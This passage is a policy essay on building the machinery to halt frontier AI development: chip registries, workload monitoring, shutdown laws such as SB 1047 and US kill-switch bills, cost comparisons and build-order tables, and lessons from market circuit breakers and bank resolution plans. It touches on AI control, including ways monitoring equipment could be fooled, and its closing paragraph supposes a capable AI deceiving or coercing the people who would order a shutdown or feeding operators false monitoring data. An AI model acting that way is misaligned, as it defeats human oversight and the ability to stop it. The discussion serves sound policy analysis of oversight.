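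Most versions of an off switch don't need a kill switch inside the chip, so neither side's case settles whether governments should build an off switch. A halt can begin with an order to the people who run each data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will end an incident, and for a large cluster that will often be the operator's own controls. Meters and cameras outside the chips can then show whether the machines stay off. This approach is slower than a remote command and depends on reaching the site, but a hacker can't use it to shut down all the world's AI chips at once.

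### Abuse of the information and the power

Officials could also misuse a monitoring system without breaking into anything. Customer records collected to make a halt possible might help tax inspectors, immigration officers or the police, who would each have a plausible reason to ask for them. A government might delay a critic's permission to use a large cluster while approving its friends' requests.

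The 2024 cloud proposal shows how easily one rule can combine monitoring with control. It would have required foreign customers to be identified, and it would also have let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for particular foreigners involved in cyberattacks, or for customers from a whole country if enough of them were involved. The Secretary would first have had to investigate and consult other agencies. Some commenters expected the threat of these measures to drive foreign customers to non-American companies, even if no Secretary ever used them.

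Better records might also make some orders less harmful, as they might have in June 2026, when Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. But an administration can more easily give an order that disrupts fewer voters, so better records could lead officials to use the power more often.

Congress could have one agency keep the register and another order halts. The first could use the register only to check compliance or carry out a lawful halt, and the second would have to justify any order to a court. An independent inspector could examine who had searched the records. These safeguards would slow officials a little in an emergency, and a determined president might get around them, but they would be easier to put in place before an agency became used to having the data.

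### What starts on the first day

| Cost | When it starts | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and customer checks | When the rules take effect | Developers, cloud companies and their customers |
| Officials, inspectors and equipment tests | Before the rules take effect | Mainly taxpayers |
| Exposure of business or military secrets | With the first detailed report | Companies and governments |
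| Hacking of built-in shutdown controls | When the first such chips go into use | Anyone who relies on them |
| Abuse of records or shutdown powers | As soon as officials have them | Companies, customers and political opponents |
| Full workload checks | Mostly at a halt, if governments accept a delay | Data-centre operators and governments |
| Idle chips and delayed products | Only during a halt | Developers, investors and users |

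The standing financial costs of monitoring are tiny compared with those of a halt. If the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents rent for $2 an hour, turning them all off would idle $2.4 billion of computing a day. Commerce's highest estimate for a year of cloud customer checks is less than the cost of two hours of such a shutdown. Even the wasteful version of the low threshold, in which each of 12,500 owners spends 333 hours on reports, would cost about as much per year as eight hours of a complete shutdown.

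Exposure and misuse are harder to compare with a halt because they may do no harm for years and then a great deal in one day. They also depend more on how the monitoring is designed than on how many companies it covers. A government that collects sealed lists and leaves remote shutdown out of the chips avoids much of this risk in normal times. But a halt would then start more slowly, because officials would have to open the lists and telephone data centres while some of the chips were still running.

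## Comparing the political price of preparing with that of pausing

Monitoring would cost far less money than a halt, but legislatures also reject cheap laws. The objection's third premise is that building the machinery would meet the same political resistance as a pause. Lawmakers, ministers and AI company staff have been accepting or rejecting parts of that machinery since 2024. Their votes, vetoes and signatures are better evidence than opinion polls of how much resistance it meets, because a senator or an employee who takes a public position has something to lose.

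### What makes a pause unpopular

A pause faces four main political difficulties. The first two in the table make up F in the earlier algebra, the difficulty of forgoing AI. The other two make up M, the difficulty created by the machinery.

| Cost | During a pause | While preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue and progress | Developers delay products and chips sit idle | Very little, unless investors expect a halt soon |
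| Fear of falling behind rivals | Immediate, if any rival can carry on | Some, since opponents may expect only their own side to stop |
| Intrusion | Inspectors check workloads, and perhaps research | Reports, customer checks and a few inspections |
| New state power | Officials use it | Officials hold it from the day the law passes |

Call these costs R, B, I and P, in the order of the table. A pause costs R + B + I + P, and preparing for one costs

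p(R + B) + aI + bP,

where p is again how likely opponents think it is that someone will use the switch, and a and b are the shares of intrusion and new power that come before a halt. Suppose the four costs are equal. Governments could leave most workload checks until later, so a might be 0.3, but b is 1 if the law is already in force. Preparing is then about 43 per cent as hard as pausing if p is one in five, and about 73 per cent if p is four in five. Much of the price therefore depends on whether opponents believe that the switch is only an option.

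### California's shutdown clause

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, is probably the closest thing to an off switch that an American legislature has passed. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to promptly shut down the training run, the model, and any versions of it that the developer controlled. Companies with large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut them off. Companies would therefore have been able to carry out an order to halt, although the bill gave no official a general power to issue one.

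OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of the state, and that the federal government should write any such rules. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticized the shutdown clause because she thought programmers would hesitate to build on a free model that somebody could switch off. Wiener had already limited the clause to copies the developer controlled. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign.

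The state Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed the final version by about three to one. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. He didn't single out the shutdown clause.

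Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but had no shutdown clause, customer checks or compulsory audits. Nobody can say which change persuaded Newsom to sign, because Wiener also dropped other things the industry disliked and revised the new bill after experts whom Newsom had appointed published their advice. The signing therefore doesn't show that reporting rules are politically acceptable and the means of stopping AI are not.

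The campaign against SB 1047 gives premise 3 some support. Opponents warned that the bill would reduce innovation and drive companies elsewhere, which are the usual arguments against a pause, although the bill would not have stopped any training runs. Parts of the industry have since fought even reporting rules. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind a campaign group called Leading the Future. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which has no shutdown clause.

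### The staff statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for much more machinery than SB 1047 contained, but in general terms. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

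This is the best evidence against premise 3, because many of these people support preparing and reject a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Others want more than preparation, including Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, who thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

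The organisers won such broad support partly through mild wording. As thezvi explains, they wrote "pacing" instead of "pause", asked for groundwork instead of action, and left out the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the result was "softpedaling". Despite the careful wording, many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down, in effect putting p in the formula close to 1. Some called any groundwork for an agreement international tyranny.

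The signatories were also a small minority of their companies' staff. On the first day they made up 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) recorded in *Pacing the Frontier* that 267 of the 1,134 signatories that day were anonymous. Nearly a quarter preferred not to attach their names even to a request for tools, and some may have feared for their jobs or visas.

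In October 2025, nine months before the staff statement, the Future of Life Institute published a stricter demand to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. It drew over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. That is about 40 times as many as signed the staff statement, but anyone could sign the institute's call, and most signatories would lose little if development halted. The staff statement is a better measure of the political difficulty of a pause because its signatories work for the companies that would have to stop.

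### Two kill switch bills in Congress

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act was the least demanding proposal, calling for a shutdown mechanism that the companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that this was the only step that looked possible in the near term. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, and a single objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure.

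Paul complained that the measure was too broad and rushed. According to The Express Tribune, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay. The next day Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy" (WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026)).

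Neither complaint is about pausing AI. A compute or cost threshold would exempt the doctors, and hearings would answer the complaint about haste. The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show how many senators agreed with Paul. But Kennedy saw "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything about AI.

The AI Kill Switch Act goes further, because it would let the government order a shutdown. It has one sponsor from each party, but at the end of November, four months after its introduction, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends in early January and says this "can be done in a lame duck session", according to Broadband Breakfast. In September, Kennedy predicted that passing an AI bill would probably be impossible even in that session. If the Act lapses, Lieu will be in a stronger position to reintroduce it, because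 House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House from January.

Many bills die in committee without anyone openly opposing them, so four months of inaction tells us little about how much opposition the Act would face. In September the Associated Press asked members of both parties about the AI bills then before Congress, and Stanciuc summarises their answers as a general expectation that nothing would move. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, mentioned the unfinished budget. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If this inertia is the main obstacle, both a modest switch and a full pause must wait for a crisis, for reasons that have little to do with the machinery either would need.

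### Bans, and a British refusal

In the same month, the British government rejected both a kill switch and a ban. Members of both houses of Parliament had proposed a "last-resort power" for the state to shut down AI in an emergency. The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears that AI will escape human control, made much the same criticism.

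The government rejected this switch because it would do too little. That would be a reason to prefer an international agreement, which needs more machinery. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had just introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and seek a global agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

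Burnham has since adopted part of the international request. On 30 November he called for urgent agreement on four safeguards, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He announced no kill switch or ban, but promised to publish proposed international standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami.

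The American counterpart to Sobel's bill, from Sanders and Casar, has not passed either. It would start a pause immediately, so it brings all four political difficulties at once. President Trump would have to sign it, and he has promised never to stifle AI's growth.

### Whether support falls as the machinery grows

If a pause is politically difficult because of the machinery it needs, opposition should grow with the amount of machinery. The table is ordered roughly from the least machinery to the most.

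| Proposal | What it asked for | Opponents and their stated grounds | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's bill | A switch run by companies | Rand Paul: too broad and too hasty | Blocked by one objection |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government shutdown orders after an incident | No vote has forced opponents to declare themselves | In committee at the end of November |
| British emergency power | State power to switch off a model | Cabinet Office: useless against development elsewhere | Government opposed |
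| SB 1047 | The means to stop training, and checks on cloud customers | Newsom: wrong test of danger. Companies: harm to innovation | Passed, then vetoed |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | International tools for a later slowdown | Some critics: a route to international tyranny | Two companies endorsed it |
| Sobel's bill | A ban in Britain | Government: not the right approach | Not law |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A ban and a temporary pause | Critics: would outlaw existing AI | Not law |

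Political support does not fall steadily as proposals add machinery. Kennedy's bill had the least machinery and was blocked by a single senator, while SB 1047 had customer checks and covered training, yet won large majorities in both chambers. Whether a proposal would impose obligations seems to matter more. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on it, and two years later endorsed a statement that imposed none. Anthropic also endorsed the statement, and by October 2026 it was circulating its own draft bill, which would make it hard for the government to block a model.

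Foreign governments' reactions may also depend heavily on who proposes the idea. According to the full title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China calls the proposal a "Cold War tactic". If Beijing sees an American off switch as a way to hold China back, preparing one would create some of the same rivalry as a pause.

Seven cases are too few to prove much, and a single governor decided one of them and a single senator another. They come from different years and legal systems, and sponsors usually leave out whatever they think can't pass, so the most intrusive ideas never get a vote. Congress also enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, so failure is normal. Suppose we treat the six bills and proposed powers as independent, final failures, which is too harsh because several are still pending. If each had a 39 per cent chance of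 success, all six would still fail about one time in twenty. Politicians' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones; a senator who fears losing to China, for example, may find it easier to talk about doctors.

### Two ways to read the record

One reading is that easily won support goes to switches that couldn't halt development. Kennedy's switch would have left the decision to companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not even have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The staff statement leaves every difficult detail to later negotiators. On this view, support will shrink once somebody specifies which sites inspectors may enter and who can order the chips to be shut off, and the objection will turn out to be mostly right.

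Early support may instead make later steps easier. Less than seven weeks after the statement, Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already called on developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly (2026)). Newsom, who vetoed a shutdown clause in 2024, ordered work to advance an AI kill switch almost exactly two years later.

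These changes could also have a simpler cause, since AI became much more capable over those two years and the Hugging Face breach frightened people who had ignored earlier warnings. Warner's remark fits that explanation better than one in which views shifted gradually. Policymakers haven't moved as far as the executives. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions to Amodei's call from governments that were still struggling to agree.

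For binding laws, the first reading fits the record better so far, since none of the proposals that would oblige developers to build a switch has taken effect. But that isn't evidence that preparing is as difficult politically as pausing. Of the two kill-switch proposals that were clearly rejected in 2026, opponents called one too broad and the other too weak, and in neither case did they say that it amounted to a pause. A fairer test would be for Lieu to extend his bill to training runs and add a register of large clusters next year, because the response would show how much of the opposition is to that machinery.

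But if each step makes the next one easier, as some advocates hope, people who oppose a pause have good reason to fight the first step, and advocates who state this hope openly will raise p. Advocates could lower p by supporting machinery that has other uses, such as chip records that help enforce export controls, and by having the law require a separate vote before anyone could order a long halt.

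## Deciding what to build now and what can wait

An off switch would be politically easier to build if governments could leave its least popular parts until a crisis. Officials could produce some parts in weeks, but others take years or depend on records that companies may no longer have. In 2025 Barnett and Scher left open the question of which parts can wait. Enough is now known about lead times and costs to attempt a rough answer.

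### Four questions for each component

1. Is its lead time longer than the warning governments are likely to get?
2. Does waiting lose something for good, such as sales records?
3. Does it need the cooperation of people who would resist in a crisis?
4. What does it cost if nobody ever uses it?

Warning here means the time from when a government accepts that it may have to stop AI development to the last date when stopping would still help. Nobody can say how long that will be. Clear test results might give more than a year, while a danger that appears only in a finished model would give none.

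Lead times are uncertain too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the fullest list of estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

How strongly a company resists listing its sites depends on when officials ask. In an ordinary year, the requirement means some paperwork. If officials want the list so that they can stop a training run two weeks before it finishes, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to delay.

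When the four answers conflict, a simple comparison can help. Preparing a component early is worth the money if

k < h × u × V,

where k is its yearly cost, h is the chance each year that governments will need a halt, u is the chance that the warning will then be shorter than the lead time, and V is the loss that having the component ready would avoid. Take a chip registry that costs $20 million a year, with h at 2 per cent and u at 80 per cent. It pays for itself if it avoids a loss of $1.25 billion, which is the value of the computing that a complete shutdown would idle in about half a day. A secure chip feature that cost $1 billion a year would have to avoid at least $50 billion, or about three weeks of shutdown. These inputs are invented, and the comparison leaves out leaked secrets and abuse of power. It does suggest that cheap records are easy to justify even if a halt is unlikely.

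### A build order

In the table, a component is dormant if officials settle its wording in advance but it has no effect until a vote or an agreed trigger.

| Component | Lead time | Verdict | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Days to months | Can be drafted and left dormant | Congress can act fast, but may write too broad a law in a panic | High |
| Chip records | Under a year | Before | Nobody can reliably reconstruct unreported resales | High |
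| Location checks by chips | 2 to 4 years | Can wait | Records and visits can do most of the same work | Medium |
| Workload monitoring | Months to install, longer to test | Before for testing, but installation can wait | Experts need time to try to fool the equipment | Medium |
| New secure chips | 2 to 5 years | Before, or not at all | They help only once they make up much of the world's stock | Low |
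| Inspectors | Months | Before, but only a small core | Recruits need experienced people to train them | Medium |
| Thresholds | Weeks | Can be drafted and left dormant | A number chosen now would soon be out of date | High |
| Treaty text | Years | Can be drafted and left dormant | Negotiators can settle much of the wording before anyone agrees to stop | Medium |
| Enforcement | Weeks at home, longer abroad | Can be drafted and left dormant | Penalties deter people only if they know about them | Medium |
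| Research limits | Months | Can wait | A stricter first threshold can cover the early months | Medium |

Location checks can wait because governments can use physical access instead, even though the checks' long lead time would put them in the "before" group on the first question alone. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Confidence that the checks can wait is only medium because a country could refuse to admit inspectors.

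Limits on research can wait. Nobody can take back a better training method once it is published, but supervising scientists for years seems too great a burden to impose for a halt that may never come.

Two slow items don't fit neatly into the table. One is security for model weights, which Scher and Thiergart include in their list of mechanisms that need an early start. Inspectors can monitor the use of a dangerous model while it stays in a few guarded data centres, but they may never be able to monitor a stolen copy. Securing weights against the most capable states could take many years, and companies have good reasons to want that security even if there is never a halt.

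It would be worth starting now on a prototype of the private facility where computers would re-run samples of a company's work, since the prototype wouldn't have to use any company's data. Each side would have to trust that no firm in the supply chain had planted a flaw in the facility's chips, and Scher and Thiergart think building that trust might take years of joint work.

### Twelve months' warning

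Suppose test results convince the US government that a year from now some company will be able to train a model too dangerous to build. Officials have only today's reporting rules to work with, but nearly everyone in Washington wants to act. The timings in the table are guesses.

| Month | What officials do | What is ready by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone the main developers and collect chipmakers' sales records | A contact list and a total for chips sold |
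| 2 | Get asset lists from the five largest owners while Congress passes a short law | Legal authority and most chip records |
| 3 | Collect smaller owners' declarations and send staff with cameras to the largest sites | The first inspections |
| 4 | Offer China a mutual freeze, and order power meters and hashing devices | Draft terms for an interim deal |
| 5 | Train more inspectors and test limits on the links between groups of chips | A design for link limits |
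| 6 | Fit link limits and meters at a few sites | The first workload checks |
| 7 | Pay hostile experts to try to fool the equipment | A list of faults |
| 8 | Fix the faults, and exchange site lists with China if it agrees | Sturdier monitoring |
| 9 | Send inspectors to a few Chinese sites and admit Chinese inspectors | The first checks between rivals |
| 10 | Fit equipment at more of the large American sites | Monitoring at perhaps half of them |
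| 11 | Choose the threshold and penalties, and rehearse the halt | Thresholds and enforcement at home |
| 12 | Stop large training runs and switch off big clusters that nobody can check | The halt |

The link limits would let much ordinary AI use continue. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but a very slow one to the outside. Answering questions needs little outside traffic because text takes up little data, whereas training across many such groups needs a lot.

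For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. A link of 10 megabits a second would take about 18 days to carry that, though it could carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text every second. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need more than 600 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers could shrink the exchange with the compression used in decentralised training, and a hundredfold reduction would cut the transfer time to about four and a half hours. Inspectors would have to account for this compression when setting the bandwidth limit. Scher and Thiergart think this approach needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though it requires inspectors on site.

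Several components would miss the deadline. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors to existing chips would take one to three years, and building up a stock of new ones two to five. Chips that can run models but can't practically train them would take at least two years to develop and test, plus time to mass-produce them. An interim deal with China would be unlikely by then, and a treaty even less likely. Some of the chips that brokers resold through front companies would still be missing.

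Preparation would save months of this year. If a registry already existed, officials could finish most of the first three months' work in a week or two. They could also skip the work of months 7 and 8 if experts had already tried to defeat the meters. That would leave more time to work on China's cooperation, the least certain item in the table.

### Two months' warning

With two months, the government would get roughly as far as the second row. The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. At that speed, an official could not enforce a halt under a new law until the seventh week. Until then, the government would have to ask companies to stop, use export-control letters to take some models offline, and bring court cases it might lose.

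Only blunt measures would be left:

- a power-down of the largest clusters, with guards and seals to keep them off
- a stop to new chip deliveries
- exemptions for a short list of essential services, which officials would mostly have to take on trust
- an offer to China to stop at the same time, perhaps backed by threats.

This is close to the Last-minute Wake-up plan. If the five biggest owners hold 71 per cent of 50 million H100-equivalents, switching off all their chips would idle about $1.7 billion of computing a day, or $150 billion over 90 days. The other 14.5 million would keep running until officials reached their owners. One per cent of those chips, working together, could match Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

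The United States and China could usefully check each other's largest sites without inspectors, by using heat-sensing satellites to watch the sites cool down. The satellites probably wouldn't detect a few racks still running in a mostly shut-down building, or identify a small site that had never appeared on a list.

A dormant law would be especially valuable in this case, because it could move the first enforceable order from the seventh week to the first day. The next priority would be a current list of sites, because without one officials might spend much of the first month working out whom to serve with the order.

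### Circuit breakers in the stock market

Governments and exchanges already maintain powers they hope not to use. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

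Before the pandemic reached the United States, the mechanism had stopped the market only once, in 1997, under an older version of the rule. In March 2020 it did so four times, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, trading stopped after a 7 per cent fall and resumed 15 minutes later. The halts didn't prevent further losses, and the index ended 16 March down 12 per cent. But they gave traders time to check their positions and find buyers, as intended, and exchanges later concluded that they had worked.

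They need almost no special reporting, because the exchanges calculate the index continuously anyway. Exchanges run industry-wide tests, and the most important trading firms must join at least one a year. After any halt, the exchanges have six months to send regulators a review.

An AI halt would be much harder to automate than a stock market halt. Everyone can see a 7 per cent fall in an index, but experts disagree about whether a model has become dangerous. Stopping trading for fifteen minutes also costs little, and the people who run the exchange can restart it themselves. The closest AI equivalent would be a pause when a model crossed a threshold in an agreed test, lasting the few days officials would need to examine the results.

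China's stock market circuit breakers show how a bad trigger can make things worse. Regulators introduced them on 4 January 2016. They halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. The market closed early that day. It closed again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that night. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI developers might similarly rush to finish a training run if they saw a halt coming. The rule should therefore cover runs already in progress, and officials should be able to order companies to save their work and stop partway through.

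### Resolution plans for large banks

Large banks must prepare resolution plans, often called living wills, which describe how the authorities could wind them up without damaging the financial system. These plans need far more ongoing work than circuit breakers do. Eight American banks of global importance and 56 foreign-based firms submitted plans in 2025, according to *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*. Hill heads the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The FDIC also has a separate planning rule that covers 48 banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026).

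The plans did rather badly in a serious test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse became the first bank of global importance to fail since governments set up the planning system. Swiss authorities had prepared a plan with foreign regulators but chose not to carry it out. Instead, as Hüpkes describes, the government issued emergency regulations that let its rival UBS take over the bank, which prevented the trouble from spreading.

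The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, still defended the system, concluding in its review that the plan had given the Swiss a workable alternative to the solution they preferred (FSB, 2023). That may be true, but nobody had carried out the plan, and years of planning had left at least one possible flaw unresolved. Hill (2025) recounts in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* that making certain bondholders absorb losses could have run into legal challenges under American securities law.

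American regulators had partly planned for the wrong outcome. The FDIC's rule favoured a bridge bank, a temporary bank that runs a failed one until somebody buys it. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, customers kept withdrawing money from their bridge banks. Hill now thinks the FDIC should usually aim to sell a failed bank over a single weekend. That was difficult in 2023, partly because staff often needed days to compare bids using the FDIC's old software. The FDIC also had no quick, cheap source of cash, and the penalty rate on its loans from the Federal Reserve cost it about $1 billion.

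Regulators have since turned against long written plans. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to excuse 16 of the 48 banks and cut more than half of the required content. It also waived that October's filings while it rewrote the rule, according to KPMG (2026). In *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), the national bank regulator called resolution planning a "compliance exercise" and wanted the FDIC to get better at handling failures itself.

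Hill finds a list of key employees in a filed plan less useful than a bank's ability to produce an accurate one on the day it fails. Officials planning a halt to AI training likewise need to know who can stop a run today, and last year's report may name someone who has left. They could call a company without notice, ask for its current list of large runs, and have it stop one for an hour. If the run used 100,000 H100s, that would waste about $200,000 of computing. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they should lose little else.

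Companies might accept such drills more readily if they got something in return. Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026) reports that banks could pay less for deposit insurance if they showed they could quickly open their data and systems to the FDIC. Similarly, officials could let AI developers that passed their drills file shorter reports. Some developers are already building shutdown mechanisms that officials could test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", although these are for stopping rogue agents and wouldn't necessarily stop a training run.

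### Leaving the rest to a crisis

The Credit Suisse rescue is a good argument for improvising. Officials had a detailed plan, but within a few days they found an option they preferred, and a government used emergency powers to carry it out. Designing a halt now risks preparing for the wrong crisis, as planning for bridge banks does, because the danger may come from a kind of AI that nobody had in mind.

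Emergencies also make politics and law more flexible. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council required every country to cut off money to terrorists. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to those attacks and to the Cuban missile crisis as signs that severe threats can bring deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may not worry enough to consider a halt until there is an emergency. If so, campaigning for unpopular machinery today could waste effort on something that would be easy to win later.

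But some of the best examples of fast action relied on earlier work. Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Treasury officials had drafted a rescue plan called "Break the Glass" that April. The law was broad enough to let them buy shares in banks instead of the bad loans they had planned to buy. This supports keeping a draft AI statute ready and leaving officials some choice about how to use it.

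The missile crisis is less encouraging on inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958, and they signed a treaty banning most tests in August 1963, about nine months after the crisis ended. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and underground testing went on for decades. Fear got them to accept the part of a ban that each side could check from a distance. In an AI crisis, governments would probably agree to power down very large sites and leave smaller clusters and permitted workloads for later.

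Fear also can't do much to speed up chip factories or the testing of monitoring equipment, and inspectors who have never worked in a data centre may miss a disguised cable. Improvising is therefore reasonable for legislation and domestic shutdown orders, which mainly need votes and signatures, but it is a poor way to handle equipment and checks between rivals.

An AI emergency may have a complication that the others lacked. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or feed its operators false monitoring data to hide the problem. An engineer who gets an urgent call from a stranger claiming to be a federal official would be right to hesitate. Officials and operators could agree in advance on contacts and a way to confirm orders in person. This would take little effort now but would be much harder once they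 had stopped trusting their phones.
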